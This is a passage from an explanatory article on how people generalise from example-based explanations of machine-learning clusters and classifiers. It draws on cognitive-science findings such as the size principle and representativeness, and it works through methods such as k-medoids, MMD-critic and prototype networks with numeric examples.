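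Suppose someone has seen two members of a category, at 2 and 8 on some scale. The prototype is 5, so prototype theory predicts that a new item at 5 will seem an excellent member. Exemplar theory predicts that it will seem a poor one if the distributions around 2 and 8 are narrow, because it resembles neither remembered item. For a list of nearly identical top-ranked items, such as 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, both theories predict that people will accept items close to 5 and doubt the rest.

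In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) asked whether people generalise from summaries or from separate memories, and largely agreed that they probably do both. In one of their examples, a person bitten by a German shepherd becomes anxious around other large dogs, but not around the neighbour's chihuahua.

Neither theory deals much with how a person came to see these particular examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, point out that most models of category learning leave this out and seem to treat examples as arriving more or less at random.

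### Extending a property to the whole category

People also use typical members to draw conclusions about the rest. Lance Rips (1975) asked participants to imagine an island where all the animals of one species had a new disease, and to estimate how many animals of the other species had it. They gave higher estimates when the infected species was typical. They also generalised more readily from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins, which the similarity between the two species doesn't easily explain.

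Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) explained such judgments by how well the examples cover the category. For a set of examples $P$ and a category $C$, coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the example closest to it:

$$\text{coverage}(P, C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(p, c)$$

Suppose that a category contains only four birds, with the similarities below:

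| Examples | Robin | Sparrow | Duck | Penguin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Penguin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Robin and sparrow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Robin and penguin | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

A robin is better evidence than a penguin for a conclusion about all birds because it resembles more of them. But if the examples already include a robin, adding a penguin strengthens the conclusion a lot, while adding a sparrow hardly helps. Osherson and colleagues found that people consider varied examples stronger evidence than similar ones.

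This suggests that people should be wary of ten almost identical top-ranked examples. But they can judge coverage only if they know what else is in the category, and someone looking at a model's cluster has to guess its members from the examples. If the examples are a robin and a sparrow, and the person guesses that the cluster contains only small songbirds, the examples will seem to cover it very well.

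### Judging probability by resemblance

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles their idea of that category. They called this the representativeness heuristic. Other researchers later gave representativeness a Bayesian definition.

In an experiment from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky gave participants short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers, and others learned that it contained 30. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be more than five times as high in the first case. Both sets of participants gave almost the same answers, apparently because they considered only how much the person sounded like an engineer.

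Kahneman and Tversky also found that people rank possible outcomes in the same order by likelihood as by representativeness. This may be the most direct reason people trust a ranking by confidence. If they equate "most likely to belong" with "most like a typical member", they will probably expect items that a model scores with higher confidence to be more typical, which was false in the earlier example with two normal distributions.

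The heuristic also leads people to neglect sample size. Kahneman and Tversky asked which of two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and the other with about 45, would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. More than half of the respondents said the two would have about the same number, although such days are more common at the smaller hospital. People may therefore think they can learn as much about a cluster from a handful of examples as from a large sample.

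### The size principle

People who misread top-ranked examples may also be reasoning correctly from a wrong assumption about how someone chose them. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) modeled this kind of reasoning in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* to explain how people learn words. Suppose a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings are still possible, but the narrowest is now much more likely, because four Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if the word applied to every dog.

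If someone draws $n$ examples $X$ at random from a category, the probability of getting those examples under a hypothesis $h$ is

$$P(X \mid h) = \left( \frac{1}{|h|} \right)^n$$

where $|h|$ is the size of the category according to that hypothesis. If the hypothesis excludes any of the examples, the probability is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours the smallest hypothesis that contains all the examples, and each new example strengthens the preference.

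Suppose that a cluster's examples are at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, and that the cluster covers either the range from 4 to 6 or the range from 0 to 10. These ranges have lengths of 2 and 10, so random sampling favours the narrow one by

$$\frac{(1/2)^3}{(1/10)^3} = \frac{1000}{8} = 125$$

to 1. A single example would have favoured it by 5 to 1, and ten examples in the same range would favour it by almost ten million to 1. Even someone who had thought the wide range 20 times as likely beforehand would now prefer the narrow one by about 6 to 1.

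But suppose the developer picked the three members closest to the centre. Both ranges are centred on 5, so if the same items near 5 exist in both cases, the developer would have picked the same three. The examples therefore give no evidence for one range over the other. Adding more of the most central items wouldn't help either, as long as they all lay between 4 and 6.

The same problem arises when the top-ranked items are extreme. Three randomly chosen examples at 9.8, 9.9 and 10 would favour a cluster from 9 to 10 over one from 0 to 10 by 1,000 to 1. If they are instead the three highest members, they give no information about how far down the cluster goes.

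Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle on 22 adults, who helped a puppet find objects with unfamiliar names among 24 photographs. After seeing one example, such as a Dalmatian, participants chose 76% of the other items at the next level up, such as other breeds of dog. After three examples of the same kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. After three different dogs, they chose 91%. The second and third Dalmatians didn't rule out any meaning that the first allowed, so participants must have been responding to how unlikely it was that all three examples would be Dalmatians if the word meant any dog.

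This effect seems to depend on whether people see the examples all at once. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) cites a study by Spencer and colleagues (2011) that didn't find it when participants saw the examples one after another. Explanations of models usually show their examples side by side, as Xu and Tenenbaum did.

### Examples from a helpful teacher

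Someone who wants to explain a category doesn't normally choose examples at random. Shafto and colleagues distinguish three ways of choosing them. In weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the category and then says whether each belongs to it. In strong sampling, they draw items at random from the category. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks the examples that will help a learner most, and the learner knows this. The model describes the teacher and the learner with two equations:

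$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\, P(h)$$

The teacher prefers examples $d$ that will make the learner believe the correct hypothesis $h$, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of this preference. The learner works out which hypothesis would have led a teacher to choose those examples. Because the teacher's choice and the learner's inference depend on each other, the model recalculates both until they stop changing.

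This reasoning makes the preference for the narrow range much stronger in the example above. Suppose both ranges are equally likely beforehand and $\alpha = 1$. A learner who expects random examples would give the wide range a probability of 1/126 after three examples between 4 and 6, but a probability of 1 after any example outside that range. A teacher who wants to convey the wide range will therefore almost always include an example from outside 4 to 6. If the learner knows this and sees only 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, the odds in favor of the narrow range rise to 15,625 to 1. Each further round of the calculation raises them again.

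| What the reader assumes about the choice of examples | Odds in favour of 4 to 6 over 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The developer took the three most central members | 1 to 1 |
| Someone picked items regardless of the cluster, and these three happened to belong to it | 1 to 1 |
| Someone drew members at random | 125 to 1 |
| A helpful teacher chose them, after one round of reasoning | 15,625 to 1 |

People choose examples that show how far a category extends. In one experiment, Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students 27 cards with lines of different lengths, most of them close to the average. The students chose three cards to teach someone about the range of lengths. Random draws would most often have produced three medium lines, but nearly half of the students chose one short, one medium and one long line. In another experiment, participants marked points to teach the position of a rectangle, and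 most of the points they marked inside it were near its corners.

Learners expect this kind of help. Shafto and colleagues showed three of the line cards to each of 84 other people and asked how likely various new lines were to belong to the same category. They told some people that a previous participant had chosen the cards to teach them, and others that the cards were a random sample, regardless of where the cards really came from. People who believed that a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines.

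Children make similar inferences about what a teacher leaves out. Lewis and Frank describe an experiment in which Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) showed children one function of a toy. The children discovered fewer of the toy's other functions when a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated the first one than when the demonstration seemed accidental. They apparently assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

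A developer who shows only a cluster's most central members does the opposite of what these teachers did. If people still assume the developer chose the examples to be helpful, they will take the small differences between those examples as the full range of the cluster.

### A bias or a false premise

People who take top-ranked examples as typical may be biased, judging by resemblance and ignoring how the developer chose the examples. Or they may be reasoning soundly from a false premise, such as that the examples are a random sample or a teacher's choice. One way to find out is to tell them how the developer really chose the examples. Those who reason soundly should then become less certain about the cluster, while those who are biased should hardly change their minds.

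There is good evidence that people take into account how examples were selected. Even infants do so to some extent, according to a study by Xu and Denison (2009) that Shafto and colleagues describe. Infants were surprised when a blindfolded person drew unlikely balls from a box, but much less so when the person could see and choose the balls.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested this more directly in a separate study of word learning. All participants saw three similar objects with the same new name. For some, an experimenter who knew the word picked all three. Others saw one example and had to pick two more objects they thought had the same name. Their picks were correct, but they chose objects that looked like the first, so the examples weren't a random sample of what the word referred to. As the size principle predicts, these participants applied the word more broadly than those who had learned from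 the experimenter.

That study involved only 14 adults and 24 children, so Lewis and Frank repeated it five times. The difference was in the predicted direction every time, but it was statistically significant only in the last two experiments. One of these had 500 participants, a sample size registered in advance. Across all seven experiments, including the two originals, the effect size was 0.53, which is usually considered medium and is about a third of the original estimate of 1.49 for adults. Lewis and Frank also cite Navarro and colleagues (2012), who found that people differ greatly in how strongly they rely on assumptions about sampling.

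Other experiments support the bias explanation. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a story about a woman on welfare and told some that she was typical of welfare recipients and others that she was not. The story made readers' opinions of welfare recipients in general less favourable, even when they knew the case was atypical. Kahneman and Tversky's participants likewise knew exactly how many engineers were in the group but barely used the information.

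The most likely explanation combines the two, with people adjusting for how someone chose the examples, but not enough. But none of these experiments tested what happens when people learn that the examples are the highest-scoring members of a model's cluster.

An experiment could test whether people consider how examples were chosen. Everyone would see the same ten examples, but one group would be told they are a random sample, another that a helpful teacher chose them, and a third that they are the ten highest-scoring members of the cluster. Participants would then estimate how much of the cluster resembles the examples and decide whether new items belong to it. If they reason soundly, the teacher group should draw the narrowest conclusions and the group that knows about the ranking should be the least certain. If they rely on resemblance alone, all three groups should give the same answers.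 The experiment could also vary the number of examples, since a longer list should narrow people's conclusions when they believe it is random but not when they know it is a ranking.

Such an experiment would need a fourth group, because people may understand that they are seeing the highest-scoring items and still believe that a high score means typical, which would fit the representativeness heuristic. Researchers would also tell this group that rare items can receive the highest scores. If only this group became less certain, people would have misunderstood what the score means rather than how the examples were selected, and a caption reading "highest-scoring examples" would not be enough to correct them. If this group gave the same answers as the others, developers would have to change the examples themselves.

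## When a set of examples represents a cluster

Step 3 of the inference, from typical items to the whole cluster, can fail even if every item shown is typical. A cluster's most typical members tend to resemble each other, so each example after the first one or two adds little information.

### Three robins

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, asked 135 students how representative three sets of bird pictures were of birds in general. One set contained three robins, another a robin, an eagle and a seagull, and the third a robin, an ostrich and a penguin. A separate group of 100 people had judged the birds one at a time and rated the robins as more representative than the other birds. But as a set, the three robins got the lowest average rating, 5.1. The set with the eagle and the seagull got 6.3, and the set with the ostrich and the penguin got 5.3.

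They found something similar with drawings of "widgets", imaginary factory products that looked like nuts or bolts and differed only in size. Another 138 students first saw 30 widgets whose sizes followed a normal distribution, then rated three samples on a scale from 1 to 10. Each sample had one widget of average size, one smaller and one larger. The smaller and larger widgets were 0.05 standard deviations from the average in the narrow sample, 1 in the intermediate sample and 2.85 in the broad sample. The intermediate sample was rated 7.1, the broad one 6.9 and the narrow one 5.2. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

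The narrow sample was nevertheless the most probable of the three, because all its members were close to the most common size. Its probability density was 2.7 times that of the intermediate sample and more than 3,000 times that of the broad one. So the students can't have been judging a sample by how common its members were.

### A Bayesian measure of representativeness

Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed that data $d$ are a good example of a hypothesis $h$ if they are strong evidence for it. Their measure is the log likelihood ratio

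$$R(d,h) = \log \frac{P(d \mid h)}{P(d \mid \bar{h})}$$

where $\bar{h}$ stands for all the alternatives to $h$, weighted by how probable each was beforehand. This gives a formula for the notion behind the representativeness heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky had defined only through people's judgments.

A fair coin is as likely to produce five heads in a row as HHTHT, but HHTHT seems more representative of a fair coin. Suppose the alternatives are a coin with two heads and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and that these are equally probable. Five heads then have a representativeness of −2.85, because the two-headed coin is much more likely to produce them, while HHTHT has a representativeness of 0.59.

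For a sample from a normal population with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the alternatives are all the other normal distributions. If the sample has $N$ items with mean $m$, and $S$ is the sum of their squared distances from $m$, the measure becomes

$$R = N \log S - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[ N(m-\mu)^2 + S \right]$$

plus a constant that is the same for every sample of that size. All three widget samples have the population's mean, so with $\sigma^2 = 1$ the formula reduces to $3 \log S - S$:

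| Sample | Sizes, in standard deviations from the average | $S$ | $R$ | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | −0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.005 | −15.9 | 5.2 |
| Intermediate | −1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Broad | −2.85, 0, 2.85 | 16.2 | −7.9 | 6.9 |

The logarithm penalises narrow samples, and the last term penalises broad ones. The score is highest when the sample has the same mean and variance as the population. The measure ranks the samples in the same order as the students did, but it places the broad one about halfway between the other two, whereas the students rated it almost as highly as the intermediate one. In the bird study, the broad set did hardly better than the robins. People disliked the narrow set in both studies, but they minded excessive variety more in the bird study.

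As the size principle implies, three almost identical widgets represent this factory badly because they are much stronger evidence for a factory whose widgets are all the same size.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths also tested the Bayesian measure on sets of three mammals, using data from Osherson and colleagues. People had judged how strongly a fact about three species, such as the horse, the chimp and the seal, supported the same conclusion about all mammals. Across 45 such arguments, the measure correlated with perceived strength at 0.80. Osherson and colleagues' coverage formula reached 0.88, which was not significantly different. The plain probability of the sample correlated at −0.31, because it favours groups of similar animals such as the horse, the cow and the rhino. Argument strength is only a proxy for how representative the animals are, but the result suggests that coverage, which requires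 only similarities between items, is a reasonable substitute for the Bayesian formula.

### Good examples and representative sets

Abbott, Heller and colleagues (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database*, adapted the measure to single items. They scored each image $d$ by $\log P(d \mid D) - \log P(d)$, where $D$ is the rest of its category. They compared the scores with ratings from 500 online workers, who judged how good an example each of 1,809 images was of one of 50 categories, such as coasts. The average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.352 for the Bayesian score, 0.220 for the probability of the image within its category, 0.212 for its summed similarity to all the other members, and 0.160 for its similarity to a prototype. All four are modest, perhaps partly because the image features covered only colour and texture and some of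 the database's labels were poor.

This experiment concerned good examples, which can be rare. Tenenbaum and Griffiths mention that "being divorced four times" seems more representative of Hollywood actresses than voting Democratic. Fewer actresses have divorced four times than vote Democratic, but four divorces better distinguish them from other people.

The Bayesian measure can even give the highest scores to items at the top of a confidence ranking. In the earlier example with two normal classes, if the lower class is the only alternative, a single item's representativeness for the upper class equals the gap between its logits, so the rare item at 4 scores higher than the common item at 1. Scores of independent items add up, so the most representative set of three would be the three highest items in the collection. A set with a realistic spread scores best only if the alternatives include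 narrower and broader versions of the same cluster, as they did for the widgets. Someone who wants to know what a cluster contains needs those alternatives, but a comparison with just the other cluster may be better for someone who only wants to tell the two apart.

### How people choose a set

People who have to teach a category seem to choose examples as a set. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 students to imagine training astrobiologists to recognise alien species. Each species was a series of pictures in which one creature gradually turned into another, and the students could pick one, two or three pictures to teach it.

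When the students chose only one picture, they most often picked the midpoint (26% of trials), followed by the two ends (12.5% each). When they chose two, they usually moved away from the middle, and their pictures were further apart than random choices would have been by 22.5% of the range. With three pictures, this difference was 33.8% of the range, and the most popular set was both ends and the middle.

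Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with those of several selection rules, using a neural network's features to measure similarity. One rule scored each picture by its average similarity to the whole species and chose the highest scorers, as a top-ranked list does. When it selected three pictures, they were at about 44%, 50% and 55% of the range. Rules based on coverage, with or without a bonus for diversity, came much closer to the students' choices. But the species had no distinct subgroups, so the study doesn't show whether people would also get the proportions of a more complicated category right.

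### k-medoids

A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest average distance to the other members. The k-medoids method generalises this to several items. It chooses a set $S$ of $k$ items that minimises the total distance from every item to its nearest medoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \in S} d(x_i, x_j)$$

A common algorithm first adds medoids one at a time, always taking the item that reduces the total most. It then tries swapping medoids for other items and keeps any swap that reduces the total further. Poché and colleagues count the resulting medoids as prototypes. The method also appears under other names. *ProtoBandit* (2022) points out that choosing prototypes by optimal transport, which measures the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, is equivalent to k-medoids when a dataset has to be summarised by its own items.

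Suppose a cluster has ten members, at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 9.0. If three examples are chosen from its densest part, at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the distances from each member to its nearest example add up to 19.1. With three medoids, at 1.3, 5.1 and 9.0, the total is 1.1.

The medoids show the variety of this cluster but not its proportions. One represents six members, another three, and the last only itself. A reader who mistakes them for a random sample will think that items like 9.0 make up about a third of the cluster. The developer can prevent this by printing next to each medoid the number of items it represents.

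*Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* sets a stricter standard, requiring every member of the cluster to be within $\epsilon$ of an exemplar. It proves that finding the smallest set that meets this standard is NP-hard, even for points on a plane, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. However, a greedy search, which keeps adding the exemplar that covers the most uncovered members, is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many members as the best possible set of the same size.

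The same work compares covering with ranking. It summarised the first Harry Potter novel by extracting sentences and measured how many words these summaries shared with four written by people. Sentences chosen for coverage scored 32.0 on average, compared with 28.1 for the top sentences of a standard ranking by importance and 24.1 for random sentences. The human summaries scored 32.8 when compared with each other.

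Another test used photographs of three politicians and a simple algorithm in place of a human reader. The algorithm recognised 48.3% of new photographs when it used the covering exemplars, 44.7% with random photographs, 44.0% with the cluster centres and 42.0% with all the photographs. The covering exemplars beat random photographs by only about 11 of 300 test cases, so this is weak evidence even for algorithms.

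### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

Kim and colleagues designed MMD-critic to choose both prototypes and criticisms. It starts from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two items are. This is usually a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance between items grows.

The method compares the prototypes with the whole dataset through the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is small when two collections have similar items in similar proportions. For $n$ items and a set $S$ of prototypes, minimising the squared MMD is equivalent to maximising

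$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2} \sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many items. The second penalises prototypes that resemble each other, a penalty that a top-ranked list lacks. The algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the item that gives the highest $J$.

The ten-member cluster is small enough to work through by hand, using $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2}$. The item at 1.3 has a total similarity of 5.82 to the ten items, counting itself. The total is almost the same for the item at 1.2, 2.98 for the one at 5.1, and 1 for the one at 9.0, which is similar only to itself. With a single prototype, $J$ is the total divided by 5, minus 1, so the search starts with the item at 1.3, which has the highest total.

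For the second prototype, 5.1 gives

$$J = \frac{2(5.82 + 2.98)}{20} - \frac{1 + 1}{4} = 0.88 - 0.50 = 0.38$$

Adding 1.2 instead would raise the first term to 1.16, but the two prototypes would be nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99. The second term would rise to 0.995, leaving only 0.17. The full search goes as follows:

| Prototype | Scores of some candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3: 0.163; 5.1: −0.404; 9.0: −0.800 | 1.3 |
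| Second | 5.1: 0.380; 9.0: 0.182; 1.2: 0.168 | 5.1 |
| Third | 1.2: 0.421; 9.0: 0.320; 5.0: 0.230 | 1.2 |

The third prototype goes to the largest group, while k-medoids would give it to the isolated item, 9.0. With two prototypes for the group of six and one for the group of three, the proportions are right, but nothing represents 9.0. The squared MMD for this set is 0.018, compared with 0.270 for the densest three items. A set of three can't match both the variety and the proportions of this cluster.

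Kim and colleagues prove that the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the highest possible score, but only if the kernel meets certain conditions. For ten items, these allow a similarity of at most 1/1,177 between any two different items, and for a thousand items, about one billionth. The example above doesn't meet them. The documentation for Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a current software version, recommends the Gaussian kernel because it satisfies the conditions, but it does so only when extremely narrow. So in practice the guarantee is of little use for a kernel wide enough to find groups. Still, on a dataset of handwritten digits, a simple classifier that assigned each new digit to the class of its nearest prototype did about as well with these prototypes as with those from k-medoids, or better.

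### How it chooses criticisms

MMD-critic next looks for places where the prototypes and the data disagree. The witness function measures this at each point:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j)$$

It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent them. The algorithm chooses a set $C$ of criticisms that maximises

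$$\sum_{l \in C} |f(x_l)| + \log \det K_C$$

where $K_C$ is the table of similarities between the criticisms. The second term keeps them different from each other. For two criticisms with similarity $k$, it equals $\log(1-k^2)$, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and falls without limit as they become identical.

The witness function takes these values for the ten-member cluster:

| Item | With prototypes 1.3 and 5.1 | With prototypes 1.2, 1.3 and 5.1 |
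|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.093 | −0.075 |
| 1.1 | 0.090 | −0.080 |
| 1.4 | 0.076 | −0.080 |
| 1.5 | 0.069 | −0.075 |
| 5.0 and 5.2 | −0.200 | −0.035 |
| 9.0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With three prototypes, the first criticism is 9.0, the item that nothing else represents. With two, it is 5.0 or 5.2, although a prototype lies beside them. One of the two prototypes, half of the explanation, represents a group that makes up only three tenths of the cluster, and because the formula uses an absolute value, the method counts this excess as a disagreement. A reader would be wrong to take that criticism for an unusual item.

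A criticism can therefore be an ordinary item, and which items the method picks as criticisms depends on the number of prototypes. In practice, many criticisms are unusual. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) selected criticisms by a different method and found that they had clearly higher outlier scores than prototypes, particularly in data on diabetes, blood alcohol and credit.

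### The pilot with four participants

Kim and colleagues tested whether criticisms help people. For each question, participants saw six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new picture to one of them. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. In three of the four conditions, participants saw the same number of example images, so criticisms replaced some prototypes. In the fourth, they saw 100 images of every species.

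| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The pilot had only four participants, all men, and each took part in every condition. If one of them had scored 50 percentage points higher with prototypes only, the advantage of criticisms would have disappeared. The scores had a standard deviation of 41 points for prototypes alone and 20 with criticisms. The pilot shows that people can do this task with a few chosen images and makes it plausible that careful selection works better than random selection, but it can't establish that criticisms improve on prototypes alone.

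The pilot also doesn't show whether the method of choosing criticisms matters. A reviewer of Kim and colleagues' paper remarked that participants might have done just as well with prototypes and randomly chosen criticisms, a combination the pilot didn't include. Another reviewer wanted a comparison with existing ways of finding outliers.

Kim and colleagues called the study a pilot and planned a larger one, but no larger experiment that isolates the effect of criticisms seems to have followed. *SAMOSA* (2025), which is about choosing data for people to label, still cites the pilot as evidence that criticisms are valuable. Xplique's version of the method lets users set the number of prototypes but not the number of criticisms.

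A larger study by Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested another way of choosing examples. The researchers picked examples that led a simulated learner to an image classifier's answer, and 631 people predicted which of two labels the classifier would choose. Participants who saw these examples, together with maps of the image areas that influenced the classifier's answer, predicted 55.0% of its answers correctly, compared with 49.8% for those who saw no explanation. The improvement is small but statistically reliable. It comes from the examples and maps combined, and none of the conditions included criticisms.

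### Minorities within a cluster

A single central item covers the least of a cluster, and people may notice this. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) collected 36 user evaluations of cluster explanations. The item nearest the average received the lowest mean rating, 1.7, and all participants preferred rule-based explanations. The comparison doesn't show how a larger set of examples would have been rated.

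The consequences are more serious when somebody uses such an item to make decisions. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Representativity Fairness in Clustering*, imagine an employer with too many job applications to read. The employer clusters them, reads one representative of each cluster, and accepts or rejects the whole cluster accordingly. The decision fits applicants close to the representative reasonably well, but those at the edge of the cluster are judged by the application of somebody quite different.

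In one example, a cluster has four applicants, at (2,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (5,2). Their average is (2.5, 2). The first three applicants are between 1.12 and 1.50 away from it, but the fourth is 2.50 away. An employer who wants to read a real application has to use a medoid, either (2,1) or (2,3), and the fourth applicant is 3.16 away from either one.

Deepak P and Abraham suggest moving the representative towards the members farthest from it. Placing it at (3,2) reduces the largest distance to 2.00 but raises the average distance from 1.56 to 1.71. Their clustering method does this by penalizing large distances, with an extra penalty for the largest. They report considerably fairer results on several public datasets, with slightly lower clustering quality.

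This distributes the error more evenly, but every member is now at least 1.41 from the representative, and an employer who reads it still doesn't learn that the fourth applicant is different. Adding a second representative solves both problems. If one is at the average of the three similar applicants and the other is at the fourth, the average distance falls to 0.69. The employer has to read one more application, but that seems like little extra work if the alternative is to reject a person because of someone else's record.

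Algorithms that choose several prototypes can also neglect minorities. *UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) argues that many selection methods use importance scores that favour large classes and leave small ones with poor prototypes. Its method gives all prototypes equal weight, and the paper reports that this represents minority classes better without reducing accuracy on the majority.

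### The cost of criticisms

In the pilot, people took about 20 seconds longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone, an increase of about a third. That may be acceptable to a researcher examining one cluster, but not to someone who has to go through thousands. Both conditions showed the same number of images, so the extra time may come from unusual items being harder to interpret.

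Readers may also take a rare item for a common one. When Kim and colleagues ran their method on photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, which they describe as "unusual, but potentially frequent". The images don't show whether one dog in ten wears a costume or one in ten thousand. In the ten-member cluster, the item at 9.0 would be one of four examples shown, although it makes up only a tenth of the cluster. The display could look the same if the cluster had a thousand members and only one like it.

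Selecting only for variety makes this worse. In *Vis-DSS* (2018), a toolkit for summarising image collections, a rule that selected the five most different pictures included one of a hand covering the camera. A rule based on coverage left that picture out and took one from each group instead. However, a coverage rule also selects isolated items if it can choose enough examples, as k-medoids did with 9.0. Similar rules can supply varied examples to someone who has to name a cluster, with the same risk.

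Weighting the examples could reduce the confusion. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends MMD-critic by giving each selected item an importance weight, which lets one procedure find both common and unusual cases. Most readers would probably find a share of the cluster easier to understand than a weight. A caption could show that example 1.3 represents 60% of the members, 5.1 represents 30% and 9.0 represents 10%.

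Even then, someone who sees items at 1.3, 5.1 and 9.0 may assume that the cluster contains everything in between. It has no members at 3 or 7, and a reader can't tell from the examples whether the collection lacks such items or the model would exclude them.

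## What examples do and do not show about a model's boundary

Step 4 of the inference applies what is true of typical items to every item up to the boundary. Even well-chosen prototypes can't support this step on their own, because many different boundaries are compatible with the same central examples.

### Same prototypes, different boundaries

Suppose a classifier sorts items into two equally common classes using a single number for each item. The numbers are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in class A, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in class B. A developer shows someone the most typical item of each class, 0 and 10. If that person knows nothing else, they will probably put the boundary halfway between them, at 5.

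The best possible classifier assigns each item to the class in which it is more common. Its decision therefore changes wherever the two densities are equal, which happens when

$$\frac{x^2}{2} = \frac{(x-10)^2}{18} + \ln 3$$

The term $\ln 3$ appears because B's values are spread three times as widely as A's, so B's peak is a third as high. Multiplying by 18 gives $8x^2 + 20x - 119.8 = 0$, with solutions at about 2.8 and −5.3. The classifier assigns items between these values to A and all others to B.

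The person is wrong about every item between 2.8 and 5. These items make up about 4% of class B, and about 94% of the items in that range belong to B. For example, an item at 4 is closer to A's prototype but is about 130 times as common in B as in A.

Items below −5.3 also go to B, even though A's prototype is much nearer. Class A thins out so quickly away from its centre that B, although very rare there, is the more likely class. An item at −6 is 6 units from A's prototype and 16 from B's, but such items are about 15 times as common in B as in A. Only about one item in nine million is below −5.3, so this error matters mainly for models that receive unusual inputs.

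Changing only B's standard deviation moves the boundary while both prototypes stay the same:

| Standard deviation of B | Items the classifier assigns to A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 6.6 and above 20.0 |
| 1 | Below 5 |
| 2 | −10.1 to 3.5 |
| 3 | −5.3 to 2.8 |
| 5 | −3.2 to 2.4 |

The boundary also depends on how common each class is. If B had a standard deviation of 3, making it nine times as common as A would move the boundary from 2.8 to 2.2.

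More examples from the centre of each class would not help, but a set with a realistic spread would help a little. Someone who saw −1, 0 and 1 from class A and 7, 10 and 13 from class B could tell that B is more varied. If they assigned each new item to the class of the nearest example, they would put the boundary at 4. That is closer to 2.8 than their first guess, but they would still misjudge many items and miss the boundary at −5.3.

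All of this assumes a classifier that has learned both distributions correctly. A real network could put its boundary somewhere else and still have 0 and 10 as the most typical items of the two classes.

### When prototypes do fix the boundary

Some models really do work the way the person assumed. A nearest-prototype classifier compares each item with a list of prototypes and gives it the class of the closest one. If $p$ is the only prototype of one class and $q$ the only prototype of the other, the boundary consists of the points that are equally far from both:

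$$(q - p) \cdot x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert q \rVert^2 - \lVert p \rVert^2\right)$$

With two prototypes, the boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. If they are at 0 and 10, the boundary is at 5, so the person would be right in this case. With more prototypes, the boundary is made up of several flat pieces, each halfway between two prototypes of different classes.

But the person has to see every prototype. If the model had another B prototype at 4 and the developer left it out, the person would put the boundary at 5 when it is actually at 2. The person also has to measure distance the way the model does. Suppose that A's prototype is (0, 0) and B's is (4, 4). An item at (3, 0) is 3 units from A's prototype and 4.1 from B's, so it seems to belong to A. If the model multiplies differences in the first feature by three, the distances become 9 and 5, and the item belongs to B.

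### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the comparison with prototypes into a neural network called ProtoPNet. In their main example, it identifies 200 species of birds. The network divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. It has ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the photograph and turns the distance $d$ into a similarity score:

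$$\log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

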